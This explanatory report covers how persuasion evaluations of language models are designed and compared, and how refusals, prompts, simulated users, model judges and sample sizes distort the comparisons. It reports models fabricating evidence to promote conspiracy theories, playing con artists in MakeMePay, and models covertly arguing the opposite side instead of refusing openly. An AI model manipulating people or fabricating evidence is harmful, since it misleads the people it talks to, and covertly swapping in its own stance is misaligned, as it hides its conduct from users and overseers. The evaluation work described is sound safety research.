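The AI lost its lead over champion debaters when its replies were short and slow, and even a length limit that looks generous may affect some models more than others. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on fifteen models, one of which capped each message at 512 tokens (a few hundred words). The cap cut off some replies, particularly from models that reason before they answer. When the researchers removed it, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one. If a new version of a model reasons at length and its predecessor did not, the same cap could make an improvement look like no change.

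AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing power AI agents could use changed both their measured capability and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. Those tests did not measure persuasion, but the finding also applies to settings that control how long a chatbot reasons.

Testers must also decide what information the models can get. If a policy changed after the old model's training data ends, the new model may win simply because it knows about the change. Giving both models web search reduces this advantage. It is also more realistic if the concern is a political campaign or a fraudster, who could easily connect a search tool. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to use fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, multi-agent setups and whatever tools work best, with resources matched to those of the people the developer is worried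 about. The reviewers rated this promise fairly highly, but wanted to know what resources the developer meant.

### Permission to mislead

A test of how well a model could manipulate people will understate the danger if the prompt forbids lying. How much this matters seems to depend on the claim. In the Science study, telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive (the estimated change was −0.7 points). But this was a weak test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

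The effect was much larger when the model had to defend something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The software then randomly assigned them a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory, and they rated their belief again. The experiments had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in belief among people who talked about something else. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check.

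| Model and instructions | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to promote it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | 97% | +13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, allowed to invent evidence | 97% | +11.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 85% | +4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | 97% | +23.2 points |
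| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | 94% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | 88% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2, allowed to invent evidence | 21% | −14.0 points |

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect by nearly two thirds when it argued for a conspiracy theory. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 without it, which was not a significant difference. So a tester who adds "be truthful" to the prompt will measure much weaker persuasion on false claims, and may see little change on true ones.

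As a safeguard, everyone the chatbot had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory then talked to a second chatbot that corrected the false claims. In the two experiments where GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, these participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

### When the model refuses

When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Its score was −14.0, compared with +11.9 for GPT-4o, so it moved beliefs about as far as GPT-4o had, but in the opposite direction. The score fell because GPT-5.2 would not argue the side it was given, and the drop is not evidence that it had lost the ability to persuade.

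In other fields, too, models with similar abilities can differ in how willing they are to use them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, on hazardous chemistry. Both answered 70–75% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%.

If a model refuses in a share *r* of conversations, and its average effect is *e* when it tries to persuade and *d* when it refuses, the measured effect is (1 − *r*)*e* + *rd*. For example, a model that has an effect of 10 points when it tries, but refuses in 30% of conversations, scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, assuming a refusal does not change anyone's mind.

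| Model | Effect when it tries | Refusals | Effect when it refuses | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 points | 0% | – | 10 points |
| New model, equally able | 10 points | 30% | 0 | 7 points |
| New model, more able | 14 points | 30% | 0 | 9.8 points |
| New model, more able, argues the other side | 14 points | 30% | −14 points | 5.6 points |

In the third row, a 40% increase in ability looks like no change. The fourth row is also realistic. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points when the accuracy rule led GPT-4o to abandon its assigned side.

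Models sometimes refuse without saying so. In one of Dementaviciute and colleagues' automated tests, models had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, and another AI model then read it and answered a question about the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, the reader model gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Evaluators who only searched for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have missed nearly all of these refusals and underestimated the model's ability to persuade.

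A model can also comply but soften its argument. In the conversations where GPT-4o followed the accuracy rule and argued for the conspiracy theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's. A transcript full of qualifications may count as compliance even though the model could have argued more persuasively.

### Why refused conversations should stay in the analysis

Excluding refused conversations from the comparison can undo the random assignment, just as it can when participants quit, because whether a model refuses depends partly on the topic and on what the participant says.

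Suppose two models are equally persuasive when they try. Half the participants hold mild theories, and both models move them by 15 points. The other half hold extreme theories, and both models move them by 5, for an overall average of 10. The old model never refuses, but the new one refuses to argue for 60% of the extreme theories, which is 30% of all conversations. Dropping the refusals leaves 50 people with mild theories and 20 with extreme ones out of every 100. Their average is (50 × 15 + 20 × 5)/70 = 12.1 points, so the new model seems more persuasive. If it had refused 60% of the mild theories instead, its average would have been 7.9.

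A report should instead give three figures for each model:

- The average effect among everyone assigned to the model, including those it refused. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It keeps the benefit of random assignment and shows what the model does with its safeguards on.
- The share of conversations in which the model declined, argued the other side or softened its case, by topic. Costello and colleagues used an automated judge from the Attempt-to-Persuade test for this, and it agreed with human coders 84% of the time.
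- The average effect in the conversations where the model tried, with a warning that this is no longer a randomised comparison.

Costello and colleagues also found a way to make the last figure fairer. For three of their experiments, they worked out whether the model would have complied if given the opposite instruction. They could then compare people to whom it argued for the theory with people to whom it argued against the theory but would have argued for it if instructed. Testers comparing two versions could adapt this by giving both models every participant's opening message, without showing the participant the extra reply, and keeping only the people for whom both models comply. The two groups stay comparable because the same rule filters both. The result applies only to topics that neither model refuses, and the method cannot catch a model that stops arguing partway through the conversation.

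Developers can do better by testing a version without the safety training that causes refusals. Google DeepMind recommends testing models whose capabilities are not suppressed by safeguards when the aim is to put an upper bound on risk. Removing the safety training made little difference for GPT-4o, because the standard version already complied in 97% of conversations, but it would matter a great deal for a model like GPT-5.2. Developers should report results for both versions, because the one without safeguards shows what could happen if someone got round the safeguards or stole the model, while the public one shows what ordinary users will get. Removing safeguards may also change a model in other ways, so testers should check that its general abilities are intact.

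Outside testers rarely have such access. They can instead use topics that no model refuses, such as ordinary policy questions, but they then learn less about the most harmful uses.

### One fixed prompt or the best prompt for each model

Using one prompt for every model is simple and cheap, and the result is easy to interpret because it shows which model persuaded people more with the same instructions. But a prompt can suit one model better than another, and a prompt reused from last year's test probably suits last year's model better. In the Science study, the newer GPT-4o's lead over the older version was larger with the information prompt than with the others, so the choice of prompt alone would have changed the apparent size of the improvement.

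Using the best prompt for each model is the better choice for judging whether a model is near a dangerous level, because it is closer to what a motivated campaigner or fraudster would do. But it compares an old and a new model fairly only if testers search equally hard for the best prompt for both. If they discover a better technique after testing the old model and use it only on the new one, they will credit the new model with an improvement that came from the technique.

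Evaluators also need to choose the prompt with one group of people and measure its effect with another. Suppose eight prompts all have a true effect of 10 points and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the eight estimates will be about 12.8 on average, just by chance. If the old model had only one prompt and scored 10, the new model would appear to have gained almost 3 points.

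A good compromise is to find the best prompt for each model in a pilot study and then test both models with both prompts. Suppose the old model scores 10 with its own prompt and 9 with the new model's prompt, while the new model scores 10 with the old model's prompt and 13 with its own. Testing with only the old model's prompt would show no change, but comparing each model at its best shows a gain of 3 points. The estimates will be less precise, because the same number of participants is split across four groups instead of two. If a study can't recruit enough participants for four groups, I would prioritize comparing each model with its own best prompt for a safety decision, and using one fixed prompt for tracking how a model behaves in a particular product.

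Testers can check their elicitation on a reference model known to have the capability, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls a positive control. When comparing versions, they can instead use a pair of models with a known gap, such as Llama 3.1 8B with and without the reward model, which were about 3 points apart. If the procedure does not detect this gap, a null result for a new pair is weak evidence that there was no improvement. Suppose a procedure has a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of reporting a false one. A null result is then 9.5 times as likely without a real improvement as with one (0.95/0.10). If poor prompting cuts the chance of detection to 30%, the ratio falls to about 1.4 (0.95/0.70).

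Google DeepMind acknowledges that prompts can always be improved further and that the right amount of effort is an open question. A workable rule is to set the same search budget for both models in advance, based on the resources a plausible bad actor would have. Within that budget, the search continues until new prompts stop producing gains as large as the difference the test is supposed to detect.

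## Replacing human participants with simulated users, model judges and games

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. The contest between AI and expert persuaders took months, while two models can argue thousands of times overnight. Researchers also can't recruit volunteers to test whether a chatbot could talk them into terrorism. Developers and academics therefore often replace some or all of the people with software. Doing so is reasonable for exploratory work, but a score that stays flat across model generations is much weaker evidence when it comes from a simulated user or a model judge than when it comes from people.

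### How the substitutes work

The design closest to a human experiment replaces the participant with a second model, the persuadee. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, the persuadee rates its support for a political or social claim on a five-point scale, exchanges seven messages with the model under test, and then rates the claim again. The score is the change in rating divided by the largest change possible, so a move from 3 to 4 scores 0.5. The results depend heavily on the persuadee's instructions. In another of their tests, the persuadee accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist.

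A third test uses a model judge, which only compares texts. The model under test writes a case for one of two debating arguments, and GPT-4o decides whether that case is more persuasive than one GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4o makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts, because models often favour a text for its position. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

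Games need no rating because the outcome is an event in the conversation. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the mark, who has just received an imaginary $100 and instructions to spend it rationally. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations per model and reports how many end in a payment and what share of the total $100,000 the con artist collects. MakeMeSay is the codeword game that xAI used to test Grok 4.20. In OpenAI's version, the opponent is GPT-4o, which learns about the game after the conversation and tries to guess the codeword. The tested model wins only if the guess is wrong.

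OpenAI's ChangeMyView test is only partly automated. It uses posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. OpenAI collects persuasive human replies, has its models reply to the same posts, and asks human graders to rate the replies from 1 to 5. It uses 3,000 ratings to calculate how often a random model reply is rated higher than a random human one. The graders judge how persuasive a reply looks, and OpenAI doesn't measure whether it changed their own minds.

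### OpenAI's scores from o1 to GPT-4.5

The scores below come from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), *o3-mini system card* and *GPT-4.5 system card*, published between December 2024 and February 2025. Deep research is an OpenAI agent for long research tasks, tested here without web browsing.

| Model | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMePay: share of money collected | MakeMeSay: games won | ChangeMyView: percentile among human replies |
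|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 27% | 4% | about 20% above GPT-4o | 80th–90th |
| o3-mini, before safety training | 79% | 9% | 73% | 80th–90th (o3-mini) |
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | below 21% | 72% | not reported |
| Deep research | below 57% | 21% | 24% | not reported |

MakeMePay measures how often the model playing the con artist gets paid and how much it collects, and the two measures can rank models differently. GPT-4.5 got paid more often than deep research but collected less, because its strategy was to ask for very little ("Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely"). A safety report that gave only one of the two figures could show either model ahead, depending on which figure it gave.

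In OpenAI's ChangeMyView evaluation, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini all scored within the same ten-point percentile band. OpenAI concluded that none was clearly superhuman, which it defined as well above the 95th percentile. But percentiles near the top leave little room for improvement to show. If the ratings of human and AI replies follow bell curves of equal width, a model that starts level with humans and improves by half a standard deviation goes from winning 50% of comparisons to 64%. The same improvement takes a model that is already 1.5 standard deviations ahead from 86% to 92%, and a ten-point band could hide most of that gain.

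A fourth test compared model generations directly by asking people which of two short political posts was more persuasive. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 without its safety training won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o. In January 2025, it reported a win rate of 53.3% for o1. The increase does not necessarily mean that o1 became more persuasive, because GPT-4o's production version changes over time and the two reports may have used different versions of o1.

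By February 2025, OpenAI was reporting only the two games and reconsidering its approach, arguing that real influence operations also depend on personalisation, distribution and repeated contact. Two months later it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. xAI was still using MakeMeSay in 2026. Grok 4.20's win rate of 8% is not comparable with GPT-4.5's 72%, because the two companies used different opponents.

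### Counting attempts instead of successes

The Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, gave models 600 statements to argue for, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to kidnap people. The model under test talks to a simulated user, and a third model reads the conversation and labels each message as an attempt or not. The simulated user is there to keep the conversation going, so it matters less if it is more gullible than a real person.

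Kowal and colleagues chose this measure partly because they think simulated users don't represent human beliefs realistically enough. They also argue that attempts at persuasion are worrying in themselves, because on topics such as terrorist recruitment even a very low success rate could do serious harm.

The update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), covered three newer models. On clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in close to 0% of cases. They also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control over AI, which earlier models had hardly ever refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every harmful request, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%.

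The Gemini comparison depends heavily on reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics with low effort but only about 25% with high effort, which is lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate. Reasoning effort made no such difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion on 75% of the topics after two sentences were removed from the prompt, including one telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

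These are all measures of propensity, which predicted efficacy poorly in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. A clumsy argument counts as much as a brilliant one, so Gemini 3 Pro's higher rate and the near-zero rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 do not show which model is better at changing minds.

### Different tests rank the same models differently

If automated tests all measured the same persuasive ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by running fifteen models through their nine automated tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. GPT-4.1 mini was the persuadee and GPT-4o the judge throughout. The researchers compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

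Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Eight of the tests gave consistent results when the researchers split each one's items in half and compared the halves, but the average correlation between those eight tests was only 0.25. Correcting for the remaining noise raised it to 0.29, and excluding refusals raised the uncorrected figure to 0.34.

The tests disagreed most on the most capable models, which matter most for safety. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five most capable ones, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. The tests can mostly identify a very small model as a poor persuader, but they don't consistently show which of two frontier models is better.

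The type of task seems to explain part of this. The average correlation was 0.56 among five tests of rational persuasion and 0.03 among the three reliable tests of manipulation. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. Its low manipulation rankings were partly due to refusals, including in every game of MakeMeSay. With only eight tests, though, the split between rational persuasion and manipulation could be a coincidence.

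Some tests may largely measure general ability. Scores on the five-point rating test had a correlation of 0.90 with a score based on knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Better reasoning may well make a model more persuasive, but a new model could also score higher on this test without getting better at changing people's minds.

Some automated tests could still be accurate. Persuasion may consist of several abilities, or one test may be accurate and the others poor. Finding out which requires comparing the tests with results from human participants.

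### How well model judges predict what persuades people

Model judges do reasonably well at predicting which text a person will call more persuasive, but predicting which text will change someone's mind is harder. Dementaviciute and colleagues' judge agreed with human verdicts about which text was more persuasive on 77% of 211 pairs.

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 807 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta and the other, a similar reply in the same discussion, had not. The models tried to identify the winner, and guessing would be right half the time.

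| What the judge did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scored each reply without seeing the original post | 54–57% |
| Scored each reply after reading the original post | 59–62% |
| Scored six persuasion strategies, which a small trained network combined | 61–65% |

When the models saw both replies at once, they tended to choose the second one regardless of its content. The judges were small or fairly old models, with OpenAI's o3 the strongest, so current models may do better. The task is also hard for anyone, because a delta depends on what one stranger found convincing. But comparing two versions of a frontier model is probably harder, since both are likely to write fluent, well-organised arguments.

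### People and simulated voters in Shanghai

Some of the most alarming figures come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that recent reasoning models are significantly more persuasive than earlier generations. All their new results come from models persuading other models, which is easy to miss because they also summarize an earlier experiment with human participants.

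The laboratory had tested ten older models on both people and a simulated voter in 2025. In an experiment with 8,913 participants, each model tried to reverse people's opinions on nine topics, such as nuclear power and a ban on disposable plastic. Each model then tried to do the same to o4-mini, which played the voter. The table shows how often opinions moved in the intended direction.

| Model | People | Simulated voter |
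|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The simulated voter was far easier to persuade than people were, with an average success rate of 76% compared with 51%. The models also ranked differently. GPT-4o came ninth with people and second with the simulated voter, while o4-mini came fourth with people and ninth when persuading a copy of itself. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.49. The laboratory took the broadly similar trend as a sign that simulated voters could be useful after correcting for the differences. That seems fair for separating strong models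 from weak ones, but not for comparing two similar models.

The 2026 results have the same weakness, and there are no results from human participants to check them against. In tests on simulated voters, Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate of the ten new models at reversing opinions (82.2%) and the highest at swaying votes on ballot measures (94.4%).

### How a substitute produces a false null or a false gain

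A simulated user that almost always gives in cannot show much improvement between models. In the 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both moved the simulated voter in 98.8% of conversations about reversing an opinion. A successor that was twice as persuasive with people could score at most 1.2 percentage points higher. The average shift in opinion could still increase somewhat (it was 4.87 and 5.21 points on a scale from 1 to 10), so testers should report it alongside the success rate.

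A poor judge can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new model's text is the more persuasive one in a share *w* of pairs, and the judge identifies the better text with probability *a*. The new model's measured win rate is then *aw* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*). If *w* is 60% and *a* is 62%, the measured rate is only 52.4%. Reaching statistical significance would take about 1,700 pairs with this judge, compared with about 100 with a perfect one.

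Automation makes 1,700 comparisons affordable. But if the judge can't distinguish between two strong arguments at all, *a* is 50% and the measured win rate stays at 50% regardless of sample size. A larger sample then only makes the false null look more certain, as it does with weak elicitation.

A biased judge can produce false gains. Dementaviciute and colleagues could not rule out that their judge favored longer answers or models from its own developer. Suppose two models are equally persuasive, but the new one writes longer answers and the judge picks the longer answer 56% of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the new model appears significantly better. The same bias can hide a real gain if the new model writes shorter answers.

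Changing the persuadee between generations can also change how persuaders rank. Liu and colleagues in Shanghai trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to resist persuasion and tested the same eight persuaders on it before and after the training. The average shift fell from 3.3 points to 1.7. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to seventh, while o4-mini rose from sixth to first. A developer who switches to a newer persuadee therefore has to retest the previous model on it.

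### Calibrating a substitute on human data

Testers can calibrate an automated test by running it on models already tested with people. The ten Shanghai models allow a rough calibration. On a straight line fitted to the table's two columns, a 10-point rise in success with the simulated voter corresponds to a rise of only about 2.2 points with people. Individual models typically fall about 6.4 points from the line, so a predicted difference between two models is typically off by about 9 points (6.4 × √2), even when their simulated scores are identical.

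A calibration designed for this purpose should do better. It would use the same topics, prompts and conversation lengths for people and for the simulation. It would also include several models close in ability to the ones being compared, because a test that separates a tiny model from a frontier one may not separate two frontier models. Testers should leave some models out when fitting the line that relates simulated results to human ones, then check how well it predicts the human results for those models.

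Training on human ratings can make predictions of readers' responses more accurate. When Labruna and colleagues asked models directly to predict readers' ratings on a seven-point scale, the typical error was about 1.5 points. A small network trained on human ratings, with the models' scores for six persuasion strategies as input, reduced the error to 0.8. They compared the network only with direct prompting, though, and guessing that nobody changes their mind might also have done well.

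Some biases are easy to check for. Testers can show each pair of texts in both orders, repeat the test with a judge and a persuadee from another developer, and see whether adjusting for length changes the ranking. When Dementaviciute and colleagues adjusted one test for length, the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.93). A second judge reproduced two of their rankings almost exactly, but a third ranking less closely (0.73).

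Even a good calibration against human results may not hold for newer models that argue differently, so each new generation needs at least a small experiment with people. Automated tests can make that experiment cheaper by showing which prompts and topics are worth testing on paid participants.

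## Testing whether a new model is more persuasive than the last

Showing that a model persuades people is much easier than showing that it persuades them better than another model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, one version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5. An experiment with 100 people in each group would almost certainly have shown that either model persuaded people. The gap between them was 1.25 points, and the experiment that detected it had nearly 20,000 participants.

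### Estimating the gain

The quantity to estimate is the new model's effect minus the old model's. Each effect is itself a difference between the people who talked to the model and a control group. If both models are in the same study, they share the control group, which cancels out:

(new − control) − (old − control) = new − old

Testers can therefore compare the final opinions of the two groups directly. The standard error of the gain is

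SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who talked to each model, and s is the standard deviation of final opinions after adjusting for starting opinions.

The main example in this section has 200 people per model and a standard deviation (s) of 20 points on a 0–100 scale. The standard error of the difference between models is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2.0 points. If the new model scores 3 points higher, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points. This interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant.

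Published results suggest 20 is a realistic value for s. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used 1,030 conversations with elite debaters to estimate the AI's lead over them to within 1.5 points. That implies an s of about 17 if the AI had the same number of conversations, and about 25 if it had many more. The 1.25-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had a p-value of 0.004, which implies a standard error of about 0.43 points. With an s of 20, a standard error that small would require about 4,200 people per model.

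For a given number of participants, groups of equal size give the smallest standard error. Assigning 300 people to one model and 100 to the other, instead of 200 to each, raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.3 points.

### Why comparing separate studies is worse

A developer may already have a result for the old model and want to test only the new one. Each study then has its own control group, and the two no longer cancel. With c₁ and c₂ people in the control groups, the standard error is

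SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/c₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/c₂)

With 200 people in each of the four groups, this comes to 2.8 points. Reducing it back to 2.0 takes 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in total. A single study reaches 2.0 with only the 400 people who talk to the models.

The formula also leaves out any real change between the studies. The control groups remove changes that affect everyone equally, such as a news story that makes a policy more popular, but they do not help if the new participants are easier or harder to persuade. For example, the advert effect that Chen and colleagues borrowed from an earlier study fell by 3.8 percentage points after adjustment, which is more than many plausible gains between models.

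Chen and colleagues also tested Grok 4 twice, in August and November 2025. On immigration, its effect was 18.8 percentage points the first time and 12.0 the second. The second estimate was very uncertain, and in that test the chatbot argued against each participant's view instead of always arguing for the same side. If these results had come from two successive models, a reader could easily have concluded that the newer one was less persuasive.

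Evaluators should run the old model again alongside the new one. This is easy for developers, who can keep their old models. Outside testers may lose access to the old model, so they should test each new release against its predecessor promptly.

### What size of gain the test can detect

A result is significant if the estimated gain is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short about half the time. To reach significance 80% of the time, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors higher than that. The minimum detectable effect with 80% power is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points in the example. With separate studies and equal control groups, it is 7.9 points.

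The same formula gives the number of people needed to detect a gain of a chosen size, δ:

people per model = 2 × (2.8 × s/δ)²

Detecting a gain half as large requires four times as many people. Detecting a 3-point gain requires about 700 people per model, and a 1-point gain requires about 6,300.

| People per model | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect, same study | Minimum detectable effect, separate studies | Chance of detecting a 1-point gain, same study | Chance of detecting a 3-point gain, same study |
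|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points | 7.9 points | 8% | 32% |
| 700 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 15% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 20% | 92% |
| 6,300 | 0.4 points | 1.0 point | 1.4 points | 80% | over 99% |

In the first row, the study has a 68% chance of finding "no significant difference" even if the new model is 3 points more persuasive than the last.

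A test can detect a true gain smaller than its minimum detectable effect. Here, a true gain of 5 points is below that minimum, but the test would still find it about 70% of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes that smaller effects are not undetectable, "only more often missed than found". Strictly, effects are missed more often than found only when they are below 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points here.

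Small studies also overestimate the gains they find. With 200 people per model, an estimate has to reach 3.9 points to be significant. If the true gain is 3 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 30% too high. A larger follow-up will probably find a smaller gain, which could be mistaken for a drop in the model's persuasiveness.

Testers should calculate the minimum detectable effect before they recruit anyone, and report it with the result. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of AI models' memory, shows how to word a null result. It found a difference of 0.009 between two methods but could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It concluded that an effect too small to detect would explain the result at least as well as no effect, and that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as much data. To claim that any gain is negligible,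 testers would need an equivalence test, with the largest acceptable gain set in advance.

If testers only want to know whether persuasiveness has risen, they can use a one-sided test, in which an estimate only has to be 1.64 standard errors above zero to be significant. This lowers the minimum detectable effect from 5.6 points to 5.0, and detecting a 3-point gain takes about 550 people per model instead of 700. Testers have to choose the one-sided test before seeing the data, and they can't use it to report a significant fall.

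### Donations, signatures and odds ratios

For a yes-or-no outcome such as a donation, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who donate. When *p* is 30%, the standard deviation is about 46 percentage points. With 200 people per model, the standard error of the gain is 4.6 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 13 points, so a new model would have to raise the donation rate from 30% to about 43% for the test to detect the gain reliably. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400 people per model.

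Reports often give such results as odds ratios. A rise from 30% to 43% means 43% more donors, but the odds ratio is about 1.76, which is easy to misread as 76% more. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates only when the outcome is rare.

The same odds ratio also corresponds to different percentage-point changes at different starting rates. In their policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found that the model without instructions to manipulate had an odds ratio of 1.25 relative to the information cards, for both petition signing and donations.

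| Outcome | With cards | With the model | Difference | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 5.2 points | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Donated | 12.1% | 14.6% | 2.5 points | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |

The first result is significant and the second is not, even though the odds ratios are identical. The reason lies in how the interval is calculated. Analysts work with the logarithm of the odds ratio, whose standard error is

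√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the numbers of people in one group who did and did not act, and c and d are the same for the other group. The smallest of the four numbers contributes most to the error. With the cards, 409 people signed but only 147 donated, so the interval for donations is wider. Without the underlying rates, a reader cannot tell how many more people acted, so a report should give those too.

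### Why two results against a baseline are not a comparison

It would be wrong to conclude from that table that the model affected signing but not donating. People often make the same mistake when they compare models. For example, two separate studies might find effects of 5 points for a new model and 2 points for an old one, each with a standard error of 2. The new model's effect is significant (p = 0.01) and the old model's is not (p = 0.32), so a report might say that the new model can persuade people and the old one cannot.

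But the gain is 5 − 2 = 3 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. The 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 8.5 and the p-value is 0.29, so the difference between the models is not significant. Even if the two models had shared a control group as large as each model's own, the standard error would be 2.0 and the p-value 0.13, which is still not significant.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern pointed out in a 2006 paper that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. This can happen even when the p-values are far apart, not just when they fall barely on either side of an arbitrary threshold, like 0.049 and 0.051. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would call strong evidence and no evidence. These correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard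 errors from zero. If the two experiments are equally precise, the estimates differ by 1.5 of those standard errors, and the difference has a standard error of 1.4, so chance could easily explain it.

The opposite mistake is to treat two models as equal because both beat the baseline. In the policy experiments, people were more likely to sign after talking to the model than after reading cards, whether or not the model had instructions to manipulate. The signing rate was 40.3% with the instructions and 38.8% without them, a difference of 1.6 points with an interval from about −2.4 to 5.5. Both versions beat the cards, but the signing rate could still be 5 points higher with the instructions than without them, which is as large as the effect of using the model instead of the cards.

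Comparing intervals by eye can also hide a real difference. In the finance experiments, the odds of someone strengthening their opinion were 4.76 times as high as with the cards when the model was instructed to manipulate (interval 3.65 to 6.21), and 3.53 times as high when it was not (2.71 to 4.61). The intervals overlap a good deal, and treating the two odds ratios as independent would give a p-value of about 0.12.

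But both odds ratios depend on the same group of card readers, of whom only 99 strengthened their opinion. That small number adds a lot of error to each odds ratio, and an analysis that treats them as independent counts it twice. Comparing the two groups directly removes it:

| Version | Strengthened their opinion | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| With instructions to manipulate | 316 | 328 |
| Without them | 269 | 376 |

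The odds ratio is (316/328)/(269/376) = 1.35, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.68 and a p-value of 0.008. Akbulut and colleagues' own direct test was also significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.016). They compared two sets of instructions for one model, but the arithmetic is the same for two model generations. Readers cannot do this calculation properly from each model's odds ratio against the baseline, so a safety report should also give the direct comparison, or at least the four counts.

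### Getting more precision from the same people

Adjusting for starting opinions is usually the easiest way to make the comparison more precise. If it reduces the standard deviation from 27 points to 16, for instance, the number of people needed to detect a 3-point gain falls from about 1,300 per model to about 450.

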